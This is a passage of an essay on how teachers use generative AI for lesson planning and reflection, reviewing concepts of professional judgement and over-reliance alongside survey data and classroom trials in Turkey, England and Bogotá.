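# AI in Teachers' Professional Learning: Over-reliance, Reflection and Professional Judgement

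## Professional judgement, reflection and over-reliance in teaching

Teachers now use generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Gemini that produces text and images on request, for much of the work that surrounds a lesson. They use it to plan and to make worksheets, and some ask it for comments on how they taught. It remains unclear whether this help frees teachers to think harder about their classes or replaces that thinking, and the two can look much the same to an observer.

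A teacher of nine-year-olds might ask a chatbot for a one-hour lesson on comparing fractions. In less than a minute, it produces a complete plan with a learning objective, a warm-up, an explanation using pizza slices, a card-sorting game, a worksheet and a final five-question quiz. The teacher has to decide what to keep. The worksheet has to go because it requires common denominators, which the school teaches a year later. The quiz is harder to judge. All five questions compare fractions with the same denominator, such as 3/8 and 5/8. Some children of this age think that bigger digits make a bigger fraction, and they would get every question right. Asking whether 1/3 or 1/5 is larger would reveal the mistake.

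Nothing in the plan is false. It is unsuitable for this class, which is a different fault, and proofreading will not find it.

### What a teacher's judgement draws on

Professional judgement is a teacher's reasoned decision about what to teach, how, and to whom. The teacher can give grounds for the decision and is accountable for it. Two teachers might keep the same fractions quiz, one because it looked fine and the other because tomorrow's lesson deals with unlike denominators and today's quiz only has to show that the children can read the notation. Only the second teacher has exercised judgement, so judgement can't be studied from the finished materials alone.

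The standard account of those grounds comes from the American educational psychologist Lee Shulman. Shulman (1986) was writing against a demeaning picture of teachers, summed up in Bernard Shaw's jibe that those who cannot do a thing teach it. He went back to the examinations that American states and counties had set for teachers in the nineteenth century to see what people once expected them to know. His lasting contribution was the idea of pedagogical content knowledge, the blend of content and pedagogy that teaching a subject requires, which he separated from knowing the content for oneself. *Content Knowledge for Teaching* explains that people before him tended to equate knowing a subject with holding a degree in it. Any numerate adult knows that 1/3 is larger than 1/5, but a teacher with pedagogical content knowledge also knows that a nine-year-old may believe the opposite, and which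 question will reveal it.

*Knowledge and Teaching* (Shulman, 1987) sets out seven categories of teacher knowledge. One is pedagogical content knowledge, and the others are knowledge of content, general pedagogy (such as how to run a classroom), the curriculum and its materials, learners, contexts, and the ends and values that education serves. A chatbot can supply some of this well. Current models can handle mathematics far beyond what a primary lesson needs, and will list common mistakes about fractions on request. But a chatbot's lesson plan will reflect what a particular class did on Tuesday, or the school's decision to delay common denominators by a year, only if the teacher types that in or corrects the plan afterwards.

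Shulman also described how teachers use what they know. InTime, a teacher-education resource at the University of Northern Iowa, presents his model of pedagogical reasoning as a cycle of six activities: comprehension, transformation, instruction, evaluation, reflection and new comprehension. The teacher first understands the material and its purpose, then transforms it by choosing examples and explanations and adapting them to the class. The teacher then teaches the lesson and checks what the pupils have understood. Afterwards, the teacher reviews the lesson, uses evidence to explain what happened, and comes to understand the subject or the pupils a little differently.

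When a teacher receives a complete lesson plan from AI, transformation, the work of turning subject matter into teaching, is supposed to be finished. The teacher can still work backwards from the plan, asking what each part is for and whether it suits the class, and may come to understand the topic better than before. Or the teacher can print it and go straight to instruction. Published textbooks and bought-in schemes have long offered the same shortcut and drawn similar complaints. In *Autonomy and agency in the age of algorithms*, Newman, Cumming and Bungay cite a report for the National Education Union, a British teachers' union, which found that centralised curriculum materials were eroding teachers' autonomy. One difference is that a textbook has usually been edited and used in other classrooms, whereas the teacher is normally the first person to read a chatbot's plan.

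How much thinking a teacher can safely hand over to AI depends on where in the work the thinking happens. Newman and colleagues suggest that worksheets and similar resources come after the core, deep thinking about a lesson, so AI might reasonably produce them. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, an Australian essay by a former Spanish teacher, gives a good example of where this could work: a teacher who has already planned a lesson's vocabulary could have AI make a cartoon using exactly those words, instead of searching for a video that might use a different word for "brown" from the one the class has learnt. But the fractions quiz is also a resource, and choosing its questions took more knowledge of children's mathematics than anything else in the plan. Teachers therefore cannot always tell from the type of document whether making it involves thinking about teaching.

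The same essay lists what planning involves: knowing the written curriculum, identifying what is essential, dividing that into goals across a unit, relating the goals to what pupils already know, and then designing explanations, modelling and practice with checks along the way. It concludes that teachers need more professional knowledge with AI than they did before, because only a teacher who could have done most of this can tell whether AI has done it well.

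### Reflection, in the lesson and after it

Reflection is the deliberate examination of one's own decisions, their reasons and their results, in order to act better. The modern idea goes back to the American philosopher John Dewey, who in *How We Think* (1910) described it as the active, persistent and careful consideration of a belief, its grounds and its consequences. A teacher who believes that pizza slices help children understand fractions is reflecting, in Dewey's sense, when asking what supports that belief and what quiz results to expect if it is true. Dewey thought that reflection starts from perplexity. If he was right, a fluent and complete lesson plan carries a particular danger, because the teacher may accept it before noticing that there was anything to be puzzled about.

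In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön, who studied how architects, therapists and other professionals think at work, distinguished two kinds of reflection by when they happen. Reflection-in-action happens during the work. Halfway through the pizza explanation, the teacher sees three children comparing the sizes of the pizzas instead of the slices and switches to strips of paper. Reflection-on-action happens afterwards, when the teacher asks why the pizzas misled the children. Griffiths, in *The reflective dimension in teacher education*, relies on both terms but warns that "reflection" has become widely used in writing about teachers and has several definitions.

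AI has a larger role before and after the lesson than during it. *Guideline 8*, a page of advice for language teachers, adds a third moment for reflection, reflection-for-action, which comes before the lesson, when the teacher has AI generate two or three versions of an activity and compares them. After the lesson, AI can transcribe the recording and offer competing explanations of an episode. For the lesson itself, the guide's advice is mostly about the teacher's own observation, for instance noticing that pupils' exchange with a chatbot has lost its focus and redirecting them.

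Researchers who want to know how deeply teachers reflect usually read what they write. The best-known grading scheme is that of Hatton and Smith (1995), which UniSA's *Levels of Reflection*, a guide for students at the University of South Australia, summarises in four levels. Applied to the fractions lesson they might look like this:

- **Descriptive writing** recounts events and does not count as reflection. "I used the pizza explanation, then the game. Most of the class got full marks in the quiz."
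- **Descriptive reflection** gives some reasons, but from one point of view. "The quiz went well because the pizzas made the idea concrete."
- **Dialogic reflection** steps back and argues with itself. "Full marks might mean they understood, or that my questions were too easy to get wrong. Why did I not notice that every denominator was the same?"
- **Critical reflection** brings in the wider setting and its values. "I took the quiz because it was there and I had four lessons to plan that evening. Who loses when I do that? Probably the children whose mistakes are easy to miss."

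The distinctions between levels of reflection are subtle. *A framework for reflective writing*, from the University of the Highlands and Islands in Scotland, merges them into three levels because those are easier to tell apart, which suggests that two readers might well grade the same paragraph differently. AI also makes an older worry considerably worse, that trainees write what their tutors want to read. A chatbot will produce a passage at the critical level for anyone who asks, so a high grade for text written with its help is weak evidence that the teacher reflected.

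### Two meanings of "prompt"

The word "prompt" causes confusion because the literature uses it both for requests to an AI system and for questions to a teacher. Properly, a prompt is the request a person types or speaks to an AI system, such as "Write a one-hour lesson on comparing fractions." A reflective question, such as "What would a child have to misunderstand to get these five questions wrong?", is one that a person or an AI puts to the teacher to make the teacher examine a decision. Many papers call this a "reflective prompt".

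*Guideline 8* shows how easily a prompt for a chatbot can be confused with a reflective prompt for a teacher. Its "reflective prompt for AI" is a text for the teacher to paste into a chatbot, asking it to act as a critical friend and pose probing questions about a debate lesson taught that day. If the chatbot follows the instructions, it replies with reflective questions. Writing the prompt and answering the questions require quite different thinking. The teacher has to decide what to ask for and what the chatbot needs to know when writing a prompt, although most of this one can be copied. Answering the questions means accounting for what one did in the lesson. A finding that one of these tasks helps teachers think is therefore not evidence about the other.

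### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong or unsuitable AI output that one should have rejected or changed. Keeping the fractions quiz without a reason is a small example. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting sound output that would have helped. People worry about it less, but it is also a loss when a teacher throws away a good explanation and spends Sunday evening writing a worse one.

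Studies often measure how well people use AI by how often they make the right decision about its suggestions. This measure doesn't distinguish between accepting flawed suggestions and rejecting sound ones. Suppose an AI writes 20 quiz questions, of which 15 are sound and 5 are flawed. Teacher A accepts all 15 sound questions and 4 of the flawed ones, while Teacher B accepts 12 of the sound questions and 1 of the flawed ones. Both teachers make the right decision on 16 of the 20 questions. But Teacher A's over-reliance rate, the share of flawed questions accepted, is 80%, compared with 20% for Teacher B. Their under-reliance rates, the share of sound questions rejected, are 0% and 20% respectively.

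| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions accepted, of 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Flawed questions accepted, of 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Correct decisions, of 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 4/5 = 80% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Under-reliance | 0/15 = 0% | 3/15 = 20% |
| Flawed questions in the finished quiz | 4 of 19 | 1 of 13 |

Both teachers are right 80% of the time, but A accepted nearly all the faulty questions. About a fifth of A's finished quiz is faulty, compared with a thirteenth of B's. Which teacher did better depends on the consequences of their errors. B needlessly rejected three questions, and so has to spend a few minutes writing replacements or use a shorter quiz. A's four flawed questions may teach a whole class something false if their answers in the key are wrong.

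The accuracy figure also becomes less informative as the AI improves. A teacher who accepts everything unread is right 75% of the time in this example, but would be right 95% of the time if the AI had written 19 sound questions and 1 flawed one. The over-reliance rate is 100% in both cases. That rate is not enough by itself either, since a teacher who rejects everything gets the best possible score, zero. A study needs to give both rates, which means someone has to establish beforehand which suggestions are flawed. This is much harder for a lesson plan than for arithmetic, because a good activity for one class may be a poor one for another.

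Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own knowledge or other evidence, is one of several causes of over-reliance. It would explain why Teacher A missed the bigger-digits mistake if A knew about it and would have spotted it in a colleague's quiz, but relaxed because the software seemed competent. If A had never heard of the mistake, A would have missed it in anybody's quiz, and the remedy would be to learn more about how children understand fractions. Teacher A may also have been in a hurry, and the table looks the same in all three cases.

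Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an outside aid, such as a shopping list or calculator. It can free effort for other thinking or remove practice that a person needs. *The Classroom AI Reality Check* quotes the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner, who distinguishes offloading from what he calls outsourcing and thinks people mostly use AI for outsourcing. He grants that outsourcing a routine email saves time and frees working memory. But he argues that skills grow through practice, so people who get the output without doing the reasoning will reason less well over time. It therefore matters which tasks teachers regularly give to AI. Using it to format a worksheet won't harm their teaching, but using it to choose the questions might.

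### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a school gives its teachers an AI planning tool for a year and then wants to know whether the tool helped them. It could have experts grade the plans that teachers made with the tool, which would measure the quality of work done with AI. It could have teachers plan a lesson without the tool and grade that, which would measure skill without AI. Or it could ask teachers in a questionnaire whether they now reflect more on their teaching, which would measure self-reported reflection.

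The quality of teachers' plans, their own skill and how reflective they feel can change in different directions. Plans might improve because the AI is good at planning, while the teachers get worse at it from lack of practice. Teachers might feel more reflective after many interesting exchanges with a chatbot, without deciding anything differently. Or the plans might be no better, but the teachers might have learnt a great deal from finding fault with them. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another. Vilcarino and Langreo (2025) report in *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students* that 69% of teachers surveyed in the summer of 2025 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, said AI tools had improved their teaching methods or skills. That may be true, but it is the teachers' own opinion and doesn't show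 whether the improvement would last without the tool. Pupils' results, which a randomised trial in Turkish schools measured, are even less direct evidence, because they reflect what reached the classroom and cannot by themselves show what the teacher can still do alone.

Teachers' skill without AI still matters even if AI is always available. A teacher in Newman and colleagues' survey gave the best reason: good output depends on good input, which depends on deep subject knowledge, and that knowledge could be lost. Checking output also takes subject knowledge. Teacher B could reject four flawed questions only because B knew enough to see what was wrong with them.

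### How many teachers use AI, and for what

In countries with good surveys, most teachers have used AI for work, mainly for preparation. The consultancy Learning First surveyed almost 3,400 teachers and more than 750 school leaders in New South Wales in 2025, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Australian students using AI to complete assessments*, and published the results in May 2026. Learning First's *New data shows school systems need to act on student AI use* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the teachers and leaders had used AI for work, and that about three-quarters of the teachers who had done so had used it to develop curriculum resources. That is somewhat more than half of all teachers, not the three-quarters that *The Classroom AI Reality Check* gives. Learning First's researchers warned that AI systems tend to favour "activity-first" lessons, which put the activity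 ahead of the knowledge pupils are supposed to gain, as the card-sorting game in the fractions plan could easily do.

The fullest figures for England come from Teacher Tapp, an app that asks a panel of teachers three questions a day and reweights the answers to match the national workforce. About 8,000 to 10,000 teachers answered its questions on AI in November and December 2025. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) found that only 12% had never used AI for schoolwork and that a majority used it weekly. Among users, 54% used it for lesson planning, 50% for making quizzes and 46% for marking, but only 11% used it while delivering a lesson. Primary teachers used it more for planning (61%) and secondary teachers more for quizzes (64%). Most used general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot rather than products built for schools.

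However, only 14% of teachers had used AI to plan their most recent lesson, 13% partially and 1% completely. Wespieser takes this as a sign that AI serves as a starting point and does not replace professional judgement. Most of these lessons were planned without AI, but it is less clear that the figure is evidence about judgement, because "partially" could mean a reworded title or the whole quiz, and the question did not cover how closely teachers read the result. Non-users seem to be held back more by caution than by a lack of confidence. Among them, 56% had doubts about AI's reliability and 35% thought it would save no time because they would have to check the output, while 19% lacked confidence in learning to use it.

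Estimates of AI use among American teachers vary with the question and the sample. The Center for Democracy and Technology found that 85% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18) had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, 69% for curriculum and content and 48% for professional development. Gallup, the polling company, also covers younger grades and gets lower numbers. For the same year, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* (Ash) put use at six in ten, with 37% of teachers using AI at least monthly to prepare lessons, 33% to make worksheets or activities and 28% to adapt materials to pupils' needs. Growth seems to have stopped since. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reported in October that 59% of educators had used AI tools in the past year, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo,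 2026) also found that use was steady.

In Brenan's survey, 64% of AI users thought it had freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. It is unknown whether any of that time goes into reflection. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* reported in August 2026 on YouGov polling in which 35% of teachers worked fewer hours and 55% worked the same hours, with the time they saved going into other work.

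In a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers in February and March 2026, reported in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Ash and Senseman found that 18% had received formal guidance from administrators on using AI, 48% had received only informal guidance and 34% had received none. Among teachers who received guidance on preparing lessons, 53% said it encouraged them to use AI. Three in ten said the same of guidance on getting feedback or coaching on their own teaching, the use closest to reflection. For most tasks, most guidance neither encouraged nor discouraged AI use and left the decision to the teacher.

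## Practising teachers who get lessons and materials from AI

A practising teacher who asks AI for a lesson usually already has a curriculum, often a departmental scheme of work, and a class they have known for months. They typically tell the chatbot only the topic, the pupils' age and the length of the lesson. The chatbot returns a draft within a minute or so. The teacher reads it, edits it or leaves it alone, moves it into slides or onto paper, and teaches from it. The teacher may put a lot of thought into any of these steps or almost none, but the chatbot's logs record only the request and the draft.

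In *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, Trust and Maloy examined civics lesson plans from commonly used chatbots. They concluded that relying on such plans doesn't make lessons more engaging or effective than existing techniques do, and that the plans missed chances to explore the experiences of marginalised people. But they studied only the plans, and a teacher who notices a gap like that can fill it. Researchers have to run trials in schools to find out what teachers do with the drafts and what their pupils get as a result.

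### The thinking inside preparation

Most of the worry about AI-written lessons comes from the view, which Kirschner defends in *Efficient ≠ Good*, that preparation is central to teaching and not clerical work around it. By selecting examples, anticipating misconceptions and putting explanations in order, the teacher comes to understand both the content and the pupils. If AI does the selecting, the teacher may give pupils the same worksheet but will understand it less well.

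In the fractions lesson, a teacher choosing between two quiz questions, one comparing 3/8 with 5/8 and the other comparing 1/3 with 1/5, has to think about how a confused child would answer each. That teacher then expects somebody to say that 1/5 is bigger, and has probably thought about what to do next. The order of the explanations matters too, because if the paper strips come before the written fractions, the teacher can point back to them when the notation confuses someone. This thinking doesn't appear on the worksheet, but it means the teacher has a reply ready when a child gives a wrong answer.

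Miller, who directs Bradford Research School in England, has the same doubt in *History with HAL 9000*. He asks whether a teacher whose quiz came from ChatGPT is well enough prepared to respond to the answers, and points out that one could ask this about any resource that a department prepares centrally. Kirschner accepts that the objection extends this far, and also objects to published "teacher-proof" methods and to relying on a colleague who has already done the groundwork. The argument therefore applies to teaching from any material the teacher didn't make. How serious the problem is depends on how much understanding a teacher can recover by reading and adapting such material, which probably varies a lot between teachers.

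### The Turkish school trial

In the most direct test, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (June 2026), Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave teachers in a Turkish chain of private middle and high schools an AI tool for ten weeks in spring 2025 and measured what happened to their students. They randomised 85 whole subject departments within 14 schools. Teachers in a department often share materials, so randomising individual teachers would have exposed the comparison group to the tool's output.

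One group of departments carried on as usual. A second received an AI teaching assistant that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, the researchers linked the assistant to a database of official curriculum materials and gave it presets for planning, homework, exams, misconceptions, differentiation (adapting work to different pupils), feedback and administrative messages. Teachers got an hour of training. A third group received the same tool and training, plus weekly emails that reported each teacher's usage and encouraged more of it. This was much more support than most teachers get with a chatbot.

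The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students, with more than 14,000 student-course pairings. Achievement scores came from standardised exams administered by outsiders, so a teacher's lenient or harsh marking couldn't affect them. The last column of the table converts each effect into a percentile, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Whose students | Effect of access to the tool | Where a student at the 50th percentile would land |
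|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | All teachers' | −0.11 SD | 46th |
| Exam achievement | All teachers' | No significant change | – |
| Exam achievement | Lower-performing teachers' | −0.129 SD | 45th |
| Confidence | Lower-performing teachers' | −0.183 SD | 43rd |

Intrinsic motivation here means how enjoyable, interesting and important students found the course. It fell more among students whose teachers had already been heavier AI users. Confidence also fell on average, though Kirschner notes that this estimate was less certain. Exam results for stronger teachers' students showed no reliable harm and perhaps a small gain.

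These effects are modest but not trivial by the standards of education research. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) cites an average effect of about 0.10 SD across more than 700 randomised evaluations of education programmes. The students of lower-performing teachers therefore lost slightly more than students gain from an average programme.

Teachers' own opinions would not have revealed the problem. Sungu and colleagues report that, on average, teachers didn't change their minds about whether AI helps or harms learning. Those who had used it more became more pessimistic, while those who had used it less became more optimistic. The researchers suggest that teachers may start out in awe of a machine that answers any request, then notice its side effects as they gain experience.

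### Did the teachers stop thinking?

In the tool's usage logs, about 66% of conversations produced materials such as lecture notes, homework, tests and syllabuses. Only 16% concerned instructional support, such as correcting misconceptions or adapting work for particular pupils, although the tool had presets for this. The median conversation contained two teacher prompts. The researchers took this to mean that teachers typically accepted what they got with little iteration, a pattern Kirschner sums up as "Ask, Receive, Copy, Use".

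The inference is weaker than it looks because the logs record only what teachers do inside the tool. A teacher who pastes a draft into a word processor and spends half an hour rewriting it leaves the same two-prompt record as one who prints it unread. Nobody watched the lessons or analysed the materials either, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, a reprint of Jill Barshay's Hechinger Report column. There is evidence of short conversations and of less motivated students, but no record of how teachers edited or used the materials in between.

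Sungu suggests that motivation fell because teachers lose their personal voice when they use AI-generated material, and lessons become more uniform and a bit more boring. This could happen even to a teacher who thinks hard and checks every line of a handout, because the handout may still be duller than the teacher's own examples and jokes. AI may also have made exercises so quick to produce that students got more of them, or learning a new tool may have taken up time during the ten weeks. The trial can't show which of these explanations is right.

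Teachers in the comparison group were free to use other AI tools. FutureEd reports Sungu's view that the findings might therefore understate the risks of relying heavily on AI, which seems right if both groups used AI in much the same way. But it is then puzzling that motivation fell most among heavy AI users. Heavy users in the comparison group presumably kept using AI, so one would expect the two groups to differ least among heavy users. Perhaps the tool led keen users to use AI for nearly everything, or perhaps it was worse in some way than the tools they had chosen for themselves.

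Discussions of the trial rely mostly on the finding about lower-performing teachers, which has two further problems. One is that exam scores bunched near the top of the scale. A student who knows more than full marks require can lose some knowledge without losing marks, and can't show a gain. Scores in weaker classes had room to move in both directions, so the exams could have shown harm only in those classes even if the harm was the same everywhere. Confidence fell in the same group and doesn't depend on the exam's scale, which gives the finding some support, although the researchers had no measure of confidence from before the trial.

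The other problem is that the researchers labelled teachers as lower-performing based on how their classes had scored relative to those of other teachers in the same department. Some of these teachers surely are weaker, but some were probably just given weaker students. If so, part of the effect may come from students who struggle more with generic material, whoever teaches them.

It is still reasonable to guess that some teachers let the tool replace their own decisions. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft and weaker ones use it unchanged. The results fit that explanation, but they fit some others about as well.

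### The English trial of ChatGPT

An earlier trial in England had a much more favourable result, and people often cite the two against each other. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, worked with 259 teachers of science to pupils aged 11 to 13 in 68 schools during the summer term of 2024. Half the schools were to prepare lessons using ChatGPT and an online guide, and the other half were to avoid generative AI. In the last five of the ten weeks, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the other group's 81.5 minutes.

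The trial is now mostly of historical interest as a test of the technology. The researchers chose the free version, ChatGPT 3.5, so that no school would have to pay. OpenAI added limited access to the newer GPT-4o after the study had started, so some teachers may have had it during the weeks being measured.

The trial's definition of preparation matters more. In the study plan, Roy, Aston and colleagues define it as short-term planning in which teachers select, develop and adapt existing materials, and they expected every teacher to have at least a departmental scheme of work with objectives for each lesson. Miller uses the evaluation's interviews to describe planning at nine schools. Seven of them planned centrally and gave teachers ready-made slides for every lesson, so somebody else had already done much of the ordering and explaining. Teachers mostly used ChatGPT for quiz questions and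 activity ideas, and for only one or two activities in a lesson.

Poet and Aston, in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, add that teachers typically used it for around a third of lessons, which makes the saving surprisingly large. A third of 81.5 minutes is about 27 minutes, so if every lesson took equally long to prepare, ChatGPT would have had to remove nearly all the preparation for the lessons it was used for. More likely, teachers used it for lessons that had no good slides yet and would have taken longest to prepare. They also recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, which may have affected the result. The Education Endowment Foundation, which funded the study, gives the time result a high security rating in its summary, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*. There is therefore good reason to think that some saving was real,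 but 31% is perhaps best read as a rough figure.

The evidence on quality is much thinner. Five science teachers, three of them with more than 20 years' experience, ranked 30 sets of lesson resources, 15 from each group, without knowing which ones involved ChatGPT. Miller lists what they looked for:

- how clear the resources were
- how far the activities engaged pupils and checked their understanding
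- whether the material suited the age and ability of the class
- whether the science was good and accurate

They found no difference. Panel members questioned the science in three cases, but the evaluators checked the ChatGPT transcripts and found no errors in them.

With only 15 resources on each side, however, the comparison would reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly a full standard deviation by the usual rules of thumb. The teachers also chose which resources to submit, and Poet and Aston think they probably sent the ones they were happiest with. The panel saw the resources as the teachers had used them, after any checking and rewriting. The trial therefore offers some evidence that ChatGPT and a science teacher together can produce decent materials. It doesn't show how good the unedited drafts were or how well the lessons would go, which the panel was told not to guess.

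The teachers' own ratings were more mixed than the panel's verdict. Of the 69 teachers in the final survey, 52% thought the resources were of similar quality, 26% thought they were better and 22% thought they were slightly worse.

The English researchers didn't test pupils. The funder originally asked for attainment as the main outcome, but Roy and colleagues calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 SD on a standard science test. Only about a third of the test would cover that summer term's topics, which would dilute an effect of 0.2 to about 0.07. Even if every pupil had sat an exam, the trial would have been too small to detect a loss as large as the one in Turkey.

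### How both results can hold

The two trials measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. One found that preparation got quicker and that a small sample of materials looked no worse. The other found that students were less motivated and that some learned less. If Kirschner and Miller are right about preparation, we would expect both results, because teachers would have sound worksheets but be less ready to use them. But the trials also differ in more ordinary ways, which should be considered first.

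The English teachers used AI sparingly, to supplement schemes and slides that people had written. The Turkish teachers used it for lecture notes, syllabuses and exams, which make up more of a course. Generic notes can affect a month of lessons, much longer than the ten minutes a dull quiz takes.

The teachers also differed. Almost all the English teachers were science specialists, and they averaged nine years' experience. They were more like the stronger Turkish teachers, whose students showed no reliable harm. So it is quite possible that an English trial with more non-specialists would have found problems, or that a Turkish trial with only experienced specialists would have found none.

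The English data give some support to the Turkish worry on one point. Teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time with ChatGPT. Poet and Aston observe that checking for accuracy may be a bigger task for these teachers. If they had checked thoroughly, one might expect them to save less time. They may have saved more because they were slower at preparing to begin with, or because they checked less than they needed to, but nobody measured which.

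Conversations were short in both trials, however, and English teachers rarely refined their prompts either. Poet and Aston regard this as a missed opportunity, since asking for changes made a big difference to the output. For instance, teachers who specified a reading age avoided text that was too dense for lower secondary pupils. Yet the panel saw no loss of quality. Teachers normally seem to keep their exchanges with these tools short, whether the resulting lessons are good or bad.

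Weaker educators don't always lose out. Tutor CoPilot, which suggests responses to tutors while they teach, helped the pupils of weaker tutors most. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review of 20 causal studies, concluded that AI tools can save educators time and improve instruction, but described the settings and applications as narrow. The English result fits that conclusion and the Turkish one doesn't, so whether AI helps may depend on what the tool does.

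*The Classroom AI Reality Check* argues that a teacher with a sound grasp of curriculum and instruction could probably use AI to teach a much better lesson than before, but that such teachers aren't typical and policy has to suit the median teacher. It predicts that the median teacher will mostly use AI to get tasks done, and the Turkish logs support that prediction. It is less clear whether that teacher's pupils suffer as a result, since average exam results didn't change.

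### The Bogotá trial

The Turkish tool let teachers go straight to a finished product. ShaIA, a tool on trial in Bogotá, requires more input from them first. It uses a large language model to plan mathematics lessons, and the trial covers grades 6 to 9 in public schools in low-income areas. The teacher starts by describing the class, for example whether it includes recent migrants or pupils with disabilities. ShaIA then lists 35 factors relevant to learning mathematics, such as aspects of cognition or of pupils' background, and the teacher picks the 10 to 15 that matter most in that classroom. It suggests teaching strategies for each of these, and the teacher chooses among them. ShaIA writes lesson plans, activities and resources only after the teacher has made these choices.

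This requires teachers to think about their pupils before they see a draft, though at a fairly general level. They tick a box for pupils who find a kind of reasoning hard, which is less specific than predicting that a child will say 1/5 is bigger than 1/3.

The first results are encouraging but shaky. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales tested pupils in November 2025, about three months after the schools were randomised. In their preferred comparison, pupils in schools with ShaIA scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), reports raw scores of 34.8% correct in these schools and 31.6% in the others. The two groups had started with nearly equal scores.

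These figures come from only 29 of the 158 schools, the ones the researchers could reach before the school year ended. The original random assignment was also not fully followed, because schools could refuse to take part and some intended comparison schools received the tool as replacements. Among the 20 tested schools from groups where the assignment held, the estimated effect was 0.06 SD, or 0.13 SD after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores. With so few schools, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. An alternative analysis gives gains of around 0.4 SD, but it relies on a handful of schools, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound.

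Even if the gain is real, it is hard to say that the AI produced it, because the teachers also got a lot of training: an opening bootcamp, three workshops, four visits to each school and three webinars. The programme cost $1,096 per teacher, of which about three-quarters paid for this support and a quarter for the software. Attendance averaged only about half. About three-quarters of the teachers used the platform, and those who did used it nine times on average. Nine uses of a lesson planner in a few months doesn't seem like much to raise test scores by 0.2 SD, though a teacher might reuse a good plan or a new approach many times. A group that got the training without the software would help show whether the AI produced the gain, but the trial had none.

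IPA reports that the time teachers spent planning stayed much the same in both groups, though the tool's makers had expected it to fall. Users of ShaIA were still more likely to describe AI as a time-saver. This finding rules out the explanation that teachers got better results because the tool gave them more free time, but they may have spent the same hours making better plans. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales scheduled the final tests for late 2026, in a random sample of schools and after at least a year of use. These should give a much firmer answer.

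### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of AI planning have a good reply to Kirschner. Teachers have a fixed number of hours, so time spent on a worksheet is taken from marking, helping a struggling pupil or sleeping. Even if preparation involves real thinking, another use of that time might be more valuable. The Education Endowment Foundation calls the English results promising partly because teachers could use the time saved for other parts of their teaching. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's American survey, 55% of teachers said AI had given them more time to interact directly with students (reported in Education Week, 2025).

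The only evidence of how teachers in England used the saved time is their own reports. According to Roy and colleagues, they typically put it into other planning or teaching tasks or used it to reduce their overall workload. Less exhausted teachers may well teach better, and if the saving keeps some people in the profession, it could matter more than any effect on a single lesson. But no trial has tested whether the saved time improves pupils' learning. A school that wants to claim this benefit would have to show that its teachers used the time well, and most schools have no way of checking.

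Kirschner's position is also more compatible with this reply than its tone suggests. He accepts using AI for low-stakes administration, to find resources, to generate possibilities that the teacher then evaluates, and as a sparring partner. The dispute is over which parts of preparation teachers can safely hand to AI, and as with the fractions quiz, the type of task doesn't always make that clear.

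Careful use also takes time. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (Mishra, 2025) discusses research in which teachers had to amend, rewrite and sometimes completely replace AI output before it was fit for a classroom. The researchers compare these teachers to the people whose unnoticed work makes self-checkout machines look more successful than they are. Expert teachers fix the problems so smoothly that the tool gets the credit, and novices who then rely on it can't make the same repairs. On this account, a large time saving may mean either that the draft was good or that nobody fixed its problems.

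Saving time on the same tasks may not be the main benefit of using AI. *The Teacher's Knapsack* (Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder, 2024) followed 24 American school teachers through interviews, surveys and six hours of recordings of them using ChatGPT for their own work. Most used it to complete tasks they had already planned, and some also used it to decide which tasks to do. The paper describes this difference using a version of the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about choosing the best set of items under a limit. In this version, the teacher chooses a set of tasks that will teach pupils what they need in the least time.

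To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a worksheet takes 40 minutes to make and a hands-on activity that teaches the same idea takes 60, so the teacher makes the worksheet. AI cuts the worksheet to 30 minutes and the activity to 15. A teacher who still makes the worksheet saves 10 minutes, while one who switches to the activity saves 25. Keppler and colleagues conclude that teachers who only speed up what they already do miss the larger gains, which come from switching tasks. They measure minutes and assume that teachers can tell which tasks are worth doing, so their model depends on the judgement that Kirschner fears teachers will stop practising.

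Sungu made such a switch in his own teaching. In Barshay's column, which FutureEd reprinted, he describes using AI to build interactive games and polls for his university classes that would otherwise take too long to make. The first output looks great, but he finds that the examples and numbers don't make sense, and he spends "an equal amount of time" improving it or fitting it to his class. He doesn't consider AI a time-saver, although his students do get the games and polls.

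## Trainee teachers who plan lessons with AI

Trainee teachers write many of their lesson plans as practice. A tutor who asks for a plan on comparing fractions mainly wants the trainee to learn from writing it. The practising teachers in the English trial benefited from spending less time on planning, but a trainee who saves half an hour this way may miss the part of the exercise that would have taught them something.

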